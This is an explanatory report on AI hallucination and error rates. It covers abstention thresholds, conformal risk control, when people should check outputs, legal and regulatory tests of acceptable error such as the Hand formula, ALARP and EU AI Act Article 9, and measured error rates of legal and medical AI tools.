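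Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% but answering it at 90%. These affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the worst model. In another test, Moon gave each model its own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two models with 14 billion parameters did much better on this comparison, but the threshold still hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions. Moon did not test frontier models, so the results are mainly a warning about how to evaluate them.

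Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. A separate program estimates the probability that an answer is right and releases the answer only if that probability is above t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained such a selector on 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, each labelled right or wrong. They compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. On new questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the selector had higher coverage than the filter (30.9% against 20.2%) and a lower error rate among its answers (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second dataset, it beat the filter but scored worse than never answering. Moon's external threshold, tuned on TriviaQA, also scored worse than never answering when applied to a different set of questions at a threshold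 of 75%.

The quality of the probability estimate matters as much as the threshold. A consistency check catches guesses that vary between attempts but misses errors that the model repeats. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested GPT-4o on ten questions, each with two contradictory sources. A filter that relied partly on consistency let through seven answers that the model should have withheld, because the model had used the same source each time. Instructing the model to abstain when evidence was lacking fixed those cases, but also made it decline one of ten questions that it had enough information to answer. GPT-4o is an old model and the test was tiny, but the reason for the failure applies to any consistency check.

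### Guaranteeing an error rate

Someone who wants a particular error rate, rather than a threshold for each answer, can use conformal risk control. This method uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions the system will face in use. None of them should have played a part in building the system.
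2. Run the system on them. For each answer, record whether it was right and a reliability score, such as how often repeated attempts agree.
3. Start with a very strict cut-off. Calculate the error rate among the answers that score above it, and add a margin to allow for luck.
4. Relax the cut-off in small steps for as long as the error rate plus the margin stays within the target. Keep the last cut-off that passed.
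5. In use, release the answers that score above the cut-off and withhold the others.

The method guarantees, with 90% confidence (or another chosen level), that the error rate among released answers is no higher than the target. The other 10% allows for the chance that the test questions were unusually easy.

The simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of test answers above the cut-off and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 answers and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 1% target is out of reach even if all 1,000 are right. Meeting that target would take about 15,000 answers without a single error. A more refined margin, which shrinks when the answers vary little in quality, reduces this to about 700. An organisation that wants to guarantee a 1% error rate therefore needs hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled examples before it releases anything.

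It also has to withhold some answers. Kotte shows that if a system's average error rate is μ and the target is α, it must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its outputs. To see why, suppose the system releases a share r of them. The released outputs can contribute at most αr to the overall error rate. The withheld ones can contribute at most 1 − r, which happens if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ αr + (1 − r), and rearranging gives the minimum for 1 − r.

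A system that is wrong 17% of the time must withhold at least 0.16/0.99, or about 16%, of its outputs to reach a 1% error rate among those it releases. Out of 1,000 outputs, 170 are wrong. Withholding 162 of those leaves eight errors among 838 released outputs, just under 1%.

This minimum assumes that the reliability score sorts the outputs perfectly, so that the system never withholds a right answer. If only half the withheld outputs were wrong, the system would have to withhold about 33%. If the score contained no information, withholding more would never lower the error rate, and the system could meet the target only by releasing nothing. Both results come from replacing the 1 in the formula's denominator with the error rate among withheld outputs. Unlike the lower bounds on hallucination, Kotte's formula needs only an error rate that a deployer can measure.

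Kotte applied the method to six open models on tasks such as answering questions and picking out names in text. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, even the best way of calculating the margin certified only 80 at strict targets. Many failed because the model was wrong too often. On one set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78% of the answers.

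The guarantee can also fail after certification, most seriously when the questions change. When Kotte set a cut-off on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusted the cut-off as feedback came in also missed the target in 14 of 16, although it helped when the inputs changed gradually. A legal research tool calibrated on federal appeals might therefore lose its guarantee as soon as a firm starts using it for local planning disputes.

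Calibration also depends on accurate grading. If the grader marks one in five wrong answers as correct, a system certified at a 1% error rate could have a true rate of 1.25%. In Moon's experiment, an AI grader agreed with human-reviewed labels on 97% of a sample of replies, and a simple text-matching program agreed on 84%. Even 97% is too low for a 1% target, because there could be three times as many grading mistakes as permitted errors. Graders can also mark correct answers as wrong, which makes a system look worse than it is. Terven and colleagues, who graded by exact matching, point out that a valid answer fails if it is missing from the list of accepted wordings.

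A guaranteed average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose 95% of released answers concern well-known cases, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 5% concern obscure ones, with an error rate of 16%. The average is 0.99%, which meets the 1% target, but a client with an obscure case faces an error rate 16 times the target. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, which requires enough labelled examples from every group.

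### A risk budget for each question

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a method that is meant to avoid the problem with averages. It gives each question its own risk budget, the highest acceptable probability that the model's answer is wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The method asks the question repeatedly, and an automatic verifier marks each attempt.

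After each attempt, the program calculates a range that probably contains the true error rate for that question. If the whole range is within the budget, the question is feasible, and the user receives the next answer the model generates. If the whole range is above the budget, the question is infeasible. If the program reaches its limit on attempts first, the question is undecided. The system abstains when a question is infeasible or undecided. In the legal example, it would ideally answer questions about well-known cases and decline questions about obscure ones.

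Mohandas tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with a budget of 40%, far higher than most serious uses would allow, and at most 40 attempts per question. The model answered all the easy questions, half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. By the paper's formula, certifying a 40% budget takes at least 17 attempts even if every one is right, but the easy questions took 9.3 on average, so the experiment seems to have used a looser test than the one the proof covers.

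Stricter budgets quickly become impractical. With the published formula and 95% confidence, a 1% budget would take about 32,000 correct attempts at a single question. The method also depends on the verifier, because if it accepts a plausible falsehood, a question can pass even if the model gives the same false answer every time. If a verifier is reliable enough to support the guarantee, it seems simpler to have it check only the answer the user will see.

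| | Conformal risk control | Chance-constrained inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average error rate among released answers | Probability of error on each question |
| What it needs | Labelled questions that resemble real use | An automatic verifier and many attempts per question |
| When the work happens | Mostly before release | Every time someone asks a question |
| Main weakness | Fails when the questions change | Cost, and errors that the verifier misses |

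### When a person should check

A person should check an answer before anyone relies on it when the chance of an error, multiplied by what the error would cost, exceeds the cost of the check. Courts sometimes judge negligence by a similar comparison, known as the Hand formula. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a check costs $10, the break-even loss is $10/0.02, or $500, so checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than that.

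| Chance of error | Break-even loss, $1 check | Break-even loss, $10 check | Break-even loss, $200 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $50 | $500 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

Different errors in the same document can therefore call for different decisions about checking. Looking up whether a cited case exists might cost a law firm $1. Even if only one citation in a thousand is fabricated, the lookup pays for itself when a fabrication would cost more than $1,000. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument might cost $200. If the chance of a misreading is 2%, that check is worthwhile only when a misreading would cost more than $10,000.

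These figures assume that the check catches every error. If it catches four in five, the $500 break-even rises to $625. Experiments are needed to measure how well people detect errors in practice. The loss should also include harm to everyone affected, because a company that leaves out its customers' losses will check too few answers.

The average error rate can be a poor guide to which outputs need checking. Suppose the 2% average combines a riskier tenth of outputs, with a 15.5% error rate, and a safer nine tenths, with a 0.5% error rate. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $400, a firm that looked only at the average would check nothing, because at a 2% error rate checking is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $500. For the riskier tenth, that threshold is only about $65, and each $10 check would prevent an expected loss of $62. So a reliability score that is too weak to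 guarantee an error rate may still be useful for deciding which outputs people should check.

Checking also changes when a system should answer. Return to the points used for the confidence threshold, with an error penalty of 9, and suppose that a check costs 0.1 points and turns every wrong answer into silence. The best policy is then:

- Below 10% confidence, decline, because the answer is too unlikely to be right to justify the cost of a check.
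- Between 10% and 98.9%, answer, but have a person check first.
- Above 98.9%, release the answer unchecked.

If no person were available to check, the system would decline to answer whenever its confidence was below 90%. When checking costs little, the system can attempt far more questions, but it needs higher confidence to skip the check. In general, it should release an answer unchecked only if its confidence is above 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of the check. Once c reaches the original threshold of 0.9, checking is never worthwhile.

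All these calculations require an estimate of the error rate, which someone has to get by checking a random sample of outputs. Finding no errors in 300 outputs gives about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A firm that stops routine checks because its tool has become reliable still needs to check occasional samples, or it won't notice if the rate rises.

### When checking costs as much as the work

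An AI draft saves time only if

drafting time + checking time + (chance of having to redo the work × time to redo it) < time to do the work unaided

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours to write. An AI can draft it in 15 minutes, but one draft in five is so bad that the lawyer has to start again, which adds an average of one hour per memo. If checking the draft takes an hour, the total is 2.25 hours, less than half the time the lawyer would need without the AI. If checking takes four hours, the total is 5.25 hours, which is longer than working without it. The AI saves time only if checking takes less than 3.75 hours.

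Some checking is bound to be this slow. To find what a summary of a 300-page medical record leaves out, someone has to read the record, which is most of the work of summarising it. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source page makes it quicker to confirm what is there, but doesn't show what is missing. Audio is also slow to check. Cook describes listening to an AI-narrated book whose producer had left in the pronunciation errors. Finding every error in a ten-hour recording takes about ten hours of listening, roughly as long as a person would need to read the book aloud.

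The effort of checking also depends on who does it. Cook notes that an experienced programmer can fairly easily find and fix errors in AI-generated code that they could have written themselves. Someone who can't program would have to learn how or hire someone who can, so Cook advises non-programmers against generating code for safety-critical systems. When an error would be serious and checking takes as long as doing the work, a careful user gains little from the AI, and users are tempted to save time by skipping the check.

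## Principles for deciding how much error is acceptable

Every confidence threshold depends on a value judgement. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should make such judgements. Courts and regulators have to make them, and they use several tests that can give different results for the same system.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when you accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk forces scientists to make moral judgements. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

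The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices made before the final conclusion, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample in a study of a toxic chemical. People who test chatbots make similar choices when they decide whether a half-right answer counts as an error.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to those who must act. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the batch once and for all, that verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the child's standard would be too strict for the monkey.

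Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that anyone who reports a probability of 95% already accepts the claim that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that claim either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal.

On Rudner's view, a model that must either answer or abstain accepts a claim every time it answers, so its threshold for answering implies a judgement about how much is at stake. If nobody chose the threshold, it is a by-product of training, including any training that rewarded guessing. On Jeffrey's view, the model should give its answer with a probability and let the user decide. That could work well for a doctor who knows how much harm a mistake would do, but less well for someone who asks about a benefit because they don't know the rules, and who may not realise that a missed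 deadline is final. This approach also requires accurate probabilities, which many models don't provide.

The developer of a general-purpose model is in the position of Jeffrey's scientist, because the same question might come from someone settling a bet or someone about to give up a job. Jeffrey also allowed for making a separate decision for each use. For AI, the developer would supply the probabilities and the deployer, who knows what the answers are for, would set the threshold. Setting it still requires a value judgement, but the deployer is better placed than the developer to make it.

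### A benefits chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. It gives 100,000 answers a year, and 2,000 of them (2%) are wrong. A wrong answer costs a resident €150 on average. Most people lose an hour or two, and a few lose thousands of euros. The expected loss is therefore €300,000 a year.

The Open Data Institute found such an error when it tested AI models on questions about British public services. One open model wrongly stated that a person raising an orphaned child could get Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. A carer who believed this would not apply for the allowance.

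An error rate of 2% would be good by current standards. The British government's digital service launched a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in its app in May 2026 (GDS, 2026). According to Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, government testing suggested that about 90% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, and in a smaller test the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found it less reliable than that on tax.

The city can pay advisers €5 for each answer they check before a resident sees it, starting with the riskiest answers. For simplicity, we assume the advisers catch every error.

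| Answers checked | Cost | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost ÷ loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10,000 | €50,000 | 1,200 | €180,000 | 0.3 |
| Next 20,000 | €100,000 | 500 | €75,000 | 1.3 |
| Remaining 70,000 | €350,000 | 300 | €45,000 | 7.8 |

### Expected cost and benefit

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

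By this formula, the city must check the riskiest 10,000 answers, because doing so costs €50,000 and saves €180,000. It can stop there, because checking the next 20,000 would cost more than it saved. That leaves 800 errors, a rate of 0.8%. Whether the original 2% rate is acceptable depends on how much checking costs and saves. If each check cost €20 instead of €5, checking even the riskiest answers would cost more than it saved, and the city could leave all 2,000 errors in place.

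Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, write that courts also weigh how much a precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would defeat the purpose of driving. If the city's checks delayed every answer by a day, that delay would count against the checks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also note that courts rarely do the arithmetic precisely, and mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between risk and precaution.

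The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The city can check an answer for €5, while a resident might need an afternoon with the regulations, so the city should usually pay for wrong answers. It would then have its own reason to do the calculation in the table. But if an answer is wrong because the resident didn't mention her savings, she is the cheapest cost avoider. This approach is attractive partly because a court only has to compare the parties, not work out the ideal amount of checking.

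Critics object that cost-benefit tests let small savings for many people outweigh a ruinous loss for a few. Money also understates harm to poor people, since €150 may be two weeks' food for a claimant but is negligible to a city. Defenders can reply by giving such losses more weight. If the city counts each euro a claimant loses as two, checking the next 20,000 answers becomes worthwhile. But choosing the weight is another moral judgement of the kind Rudner described, and no weight gives someone who loses her rent money a reason to accept that other people's convenience mattered more.

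### Reasonable practicability

The second test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The English Court of Appeal held that an employer who must do what is "reasonably practicable" can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safety engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

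Under ALARP, the city would have to check the next 20,000 answers too, because a cost of 1.3 times the loss avoided is not grossly disproportionate. It could probably skip the remaining 70,000, where the cost is 7.8 times the loss avoided. That would leave 300 errors, a rate of 0.3%.

"Grossly" has no fixed meaning. If costs become grossly disproportionate at twice the loss avoided, the city can stop at 0.3%, but if the multiple is ten, it has to check every answer. Some risk managers use a higher multiple for greater risks, but they still have to choose the numbers. The city would also spend €25,000 more on the middle group than residents would gain, money it could have spent on more advisers. Fraser and Bello y Villarino defend the tilt towards safety because the evidence about new technology is uncertain, and commercial providers have an interest in interpreting it in favour of lower costs.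 A margin for safety helps to offset that bias.

Another weakness of ALARP is that a very dangerous system could pass if every effective precaution is extremely expensive. To prevent this, safety regulators usually set a ceiling above which a risk is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

### Parity with the service it replaces

A common test of whether an AI system is good enough, that it makes no more errors than the people who do the job now, can overlook those who get no answer. Suppose the city's telephone advisers give wrong answers 1% of the time but can take only 60,000 of the 100,000 calls. The chatbot fails the test because its error rate per answer is higher, yet it gives 98,000 residents a right answer, while the telephone line gives 59,400 a right answer and leaves 40,000 with none.

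The chatbot gives 1,400 more wrong answers than the advisers, and these cost residents €210,000. It still does less harm overall if going without an answer costs each of those 40,000 people more than €5.25 on average. The result therefore depends on what residents would otherwise use. At eleven at night, when no adviser is available, that may well be a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested on local benefits.

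Parity can make a bad service the standard. If the advisers were wrong 10% of the time, a chatbot that was wrong 9% of the time would pass, even if a cheap fix could halve its errors. The city can avoid this by using parity to decide whether to switch to the chatbot, and a cost test to decide how much to improve it afterwards. It should also compare the harm from each service's errors, not just their number. An adviser might be wrong mainly on complicated cases, where residents expect to have to double-check, while a chatbot might be wrong on simple ones.

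### A limit for each person

None of these tests limits the error rate for any particular group. Suppose that 5,000 of the chatbot's answers go to residents with an unusual immigration status, and 20% of those answers are wrong. This group receives half of all wrong answers, while everyone else faces an error rate of about 1%. The chatbot would break a rule that no recognisable group may face an error rate above 5%, however low its average error rate. The city could comply by referring these residents to an adviser.

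Strictly applying the principle that nobody may suffer for the sake of the average would mean closing every advice service, because human advisers also sometimes give advice that ruins people. It could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, since a resident facing a three-week wait for an adviser might prefer an immediate answer that is right 80% of the time.

The best reply is that the limit should cap the risk each person faces before asking, not guarantee that nobody will lose out. A resident has good reason to accept a small risk in return for a quick answer if she knows about the risk and can have her claim reopened when the answer was wrong. She has much less reason to accept a 20% risk when her neighbour faces 1%. If the queue really is three weeks long, that is a stronger reason to hire advisers for her group than to raise the limit.

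### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers of these systems to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". It gives no number and does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

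Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. This duty covers only risks that they can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. Before releasing a system, they must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but they have to choose the thresholds themselves. A company could set a 2% error limit for its chatbot in advance and show that the chatbot meets it without showing that 2% is acceptable.

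The Commission's first draft, from 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable because companies can always add another safeguard, so they would eventually stop without giving an honest reason. When medical device makers faced a similar rule, some consultants advised them to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and involved outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. The final text includes Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility, but Article 9 omits "reasonably" before "judged" and the reference to stakeholders.

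Scholars disagree about who should decide how much error is acceptable. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk by society's current values, as ISO/IEC does, which leaves open who speaks for society. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets Article 9 as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). He expects developers to make the design choices while standards bodies and regulators gradually work out acceptable levels, and he accepts that this takes political and ethical judgement. His interpretation is plausible, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 9, which calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements and does not mention ALARP's test of gross disproportion.

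Fraser and Bello y Villarino are more suspicious of leaving the decision to developers and standards bodies. They point out that standards bodies typically consist of industry insiders with little human rights experience. If "state of the art" comes to mean ordinary industry practice, the largest companies will in effect set the limit. They give the example of Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They want a regulator with political legitimacy to issue guidance and the people affected to have a say.

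Dividing the work, much as Jeffrey suggested, could settle part of this dispute. The provider is best placed to measure how often a system is wrong. Claimants and their advisers know better what a missed payment does to a household, and building a chatbot doesn't qualify a company to judge how bad that is.

Article 9 may not apply to the city's chatbot. In draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it evaluates whether a person is eligible for benefits. This includes a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular application. The guidelines exclude a system that matches people with suitable support services and fills in parts of their applications. They don't discuss a chatbot that advises the public. A public chatbot that only explains the rules would probably fall outside Article 9, although its errors could cost residents just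 as much.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a regulation passed in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as decisions about benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for certain systems intended for public authorities. It lists guidelines on only one part of Article 9, the paragraph that lets companies combine these duties with risk procedures they already follow, and none on what counts as acceptable.

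### What people say they will accept

Most of the surveys on acceptable error come from medical imaging. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of staff at a Copenhagen hospital where a new AI system for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays had misclassified its first patient. At a meeting in February 2022, staff were asked how often human readers, and then AI, could acceptably make mistakes on such X-rays. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

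The sample was small, with 44 people from the radiology department, including secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. Lenskjold and colleagues had excluded as an outlier a 45th person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would bring the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. A calculation from the published figures puts the resulting p-value at about 0.07, up from 0.002, so the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

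In an earlier test against experts, human readers had error rates of 10–14% on the same kind of X-ray, and the AI system's was 13%. The staff were therefore willing to accept roughly the actual human error rate from human readers, but not from an AI system.

Other studies have found that people hold AI to higher standards. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered about 630 eye, skin and imaging specialists. Of these, 64% thought that AI for disease screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80% thought the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were far more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did, because they saw human mistakes as understandable and expected technology to work. Silverberg reported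 in a radiology society's news bulletin that only 20.4% of surveyed patients would accept AI as the sole reader of their scans, even if it were quicker or more accurate.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked a different kind of question and got a different result. People with the eye disease ranked combinations of features, so they had to trade one against another. They cared most about the error rate and whether the decision was checked. They cared much less whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly minded which of the two checked it.

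Experience can also change what people accept. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* is a study of AI that prioritises chest X-rays in the British health service. Radiologists and radiographers predicted they would tolerate some false alarms to miss fewer cancers, but after using the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable.

These studies don't cover chatbots or benefits advice, and their participants differ too much for a direct comparison. They suggest that people demand near-perfection from AI when they consider it in isolation, but care less about who makes the decision when they have to choose between realistic options. A regulator who took 6.8% as the public's limit would be relying on staff answers that might have been different a month earlier, before the first patient's misdiagnosis.

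### Whether machines should face a stricter limit

Machines' errors can be correlated, which is one good reason to be stricter with them. Human advisers misunderstand different rules, and each misleads only their own clients, but a chatbot that gets a rule wrong may mislead everyone who asks about it. Suppose the city's 100,000 questions fall evenly into 50 topics, and the chatbot has a 2% chance of getting each topic wrong for everybody. The expected number of wrong answers is still 2,000, but the city now has a 36% chance of no errors, a 37% chance of 2,000, and a 26% chance of 4,000 or more. If the errors were independent, the total would nearly always be between 1,900 and 2,100. A bad year could overwhelm an appeals office that could have handled the average. Residents also couldn't catch these errors by asking the chatbot again.

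Correlated errors are easier to repair, though. Once the city finds the mistake, it can correct it for everyone and use its records to contact those who received the wrong answer, whereas an adviser's mistake on the telephone may leave no record. Correlation is therefore as much a reason to monitor the system and keep records as to demand a lower error rate, except where the harm is irreversible by the time anyone notices.

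The Hand formula already accounts for scale. Suppose a one-off improvement costs €60,000 and halves the error rate for a year. For the city, it is worthwhile because it prevents 1,000 errors that would have cost €150,000. An office that answers 2,000 questions a year would prevent 20 errors and save €3,000, far less than the improvement costs. A high-volume system should therefore usually have a lower error rate than a small office, whether or not it uses AI.

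People also complain that a machine leaves them with no one to blame. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive coworkers partly because they know and like them, and they have no such goodwill toward a chatbot. But a resident who has missed a payment mainly needs the money and a reopened claim, and the city can provide both. If the law makes no one responsible, a stricter error limit partly makes up for that, but making someone responsible would be better.

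Lowering the error rate may also lead users to trust a system more and check it less, which Li, Yi and Chen (2025) call the "accuracy paradox" in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an invented example, if 10% of answers are wrong and users notice nine in ten of the errors, they act on wrong answers 1% of the time. If only 2% are wrong but users notice just four in ten of the errors, that rate rises to 1.2%. The paper's argument is conceptual, but it gives regulators a reason to limit the errors that people act on as well as those the system produces.

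However, refusing a tool that is better than the alternative also does harm. If a hospital turned the Copenhagen averages into limits, it would reject an AI system that misread 7% of knee X-rays and keep human readers who misread 11%. Its patients would receive 400 more wrong readings for every 10,000 X-rays. That could be the right decision if the AI's errors were worse or harder to catch, but each one would have to do nearly 1.6 times as much harm as a human error for the two options to be equally harmful.

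## Measured error rates in law, medicine and general questions

Published hallucination rates for AI models range from under 2% to 94%. To measure a rate, researchers choose tasks, decide what counts as an error, grade the outputs, and divide the number of errors by a chosen total. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points. Readers need to know how testers measured a system's error rate before comparing it with the rate they have decided to accept.

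### Legal research tools

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database of real cases and a language model writes an answer from the results. This ought to prevent most invented cases, because the model has the real text to work from. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, claimed the technique cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

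Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote just over 200 legal questions and registered them in advance to guard against choosing questions to fit the results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, then graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no proper citation.

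The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 and much less often than the general-purpose models in earlier research, which hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two, which puts them at about 17% each. With so few questions, chance could shift each rate by five or six points, too little to explain the 16-point gap between Westlaw's tool and the others.

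Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a 17% hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

The clash with the advertising depends partly on what counts as an error. A tool can link only to real cases and still misstate the law. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the court had since overruled. LexisNexis's claim about linked citations could still be true despite that error. Westlaw's tool made a different kind of mistake when it described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

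Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval doesn't solve the problem. Search software looks for text that resembles the question, but a similar passage may come from the wrong court or decade. Some legal questions have no settled answer to retrieve. If a general rule appears far more often in the training data than its exception, the model may follow the rule even when the search has found the exception.

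The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI but left out the main AI product for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Critics said the two products weren't comparable, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*. The researchers added the Westlaw product in an update at the end of May 2024, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

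The study's age is now a more serious objection. Magesh and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2025, but the tests date from 2024 at the latest. In April 2026, beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* warned that the products appeared to be older versions. It also pointed to *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One bad brief shows that newer tools still make mistakes, but not how often. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17% to 33% range in the present tense. That range is too old to use as the current error rate of a product on sale.

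Newer tests grade finished work instead of answers to single questions. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. A panel of three judges grades each document against a list of criteria, and the current version also compares it with the source files. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule is closer to how a court would treat a brief with one invented case. The score is not a hallucination rate, because a document can also fail for leaving out a clause.

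### Clinical notes and medical chatbots

AI note-taking systems draft records of conversations between doctors and patients. In the trial mentioned earlier, 11.5% of 356 AI-drafted notes contained hallucinations and 18% had omissions. If each note made 40 statements and hallucinations occurred independently, the 11.5% rate per note would correspond to about 0.3% of statements. A hospital choosing between two vendors could easily compare one's per-note rate with the other's per-statement rate.

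Omissions are harder to count because there is no list of everything a note might have included. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers grade medical summaries. Graders generally treat a fact as omitted if a medical professional would have included it, so an omission rate depends partly on who does the grading. Many studies rely on a single grader, and those with several don't always report how well the graders agreed.

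How much a serious error counts also depends on the scoring method. Yes-or-no grading gives a wrong dose and a wrong appointment time the same weight. Some researchers instead count how many characters someone must change to make the text acceptable. By that measure, a missing "no" in "no known allergies" counts far less than a clumsy but harmless paragraph.

Med-HALT, a test of hallucination in medical models, awards one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. If declining to answer earns nothing, the confidence threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A model would score best by answering whenever it was more than 20% sure, which is a poor policy for medical advice.

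OpenAI tests medical chatbots with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 58.3 out of 100 for the model. A reply can lose points for failing to ask a useful question as well as for stating a falsehood, so this score doesn't mean that 42% of the model's medical answers were wrong. The score also depends heavily on which conversations testers select. The same model scores 36.6 on the "Hard" version and 95.5 on the "Consensus" version.

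On a version built around clinicians' work, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before adjustment for length, its score was 68.2. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 because longer replies have more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI revised Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the tests incorrectly. The improvement may well be real, but the scores don't measure how many false statements a patient would receive.

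### The range from 22% to 94%

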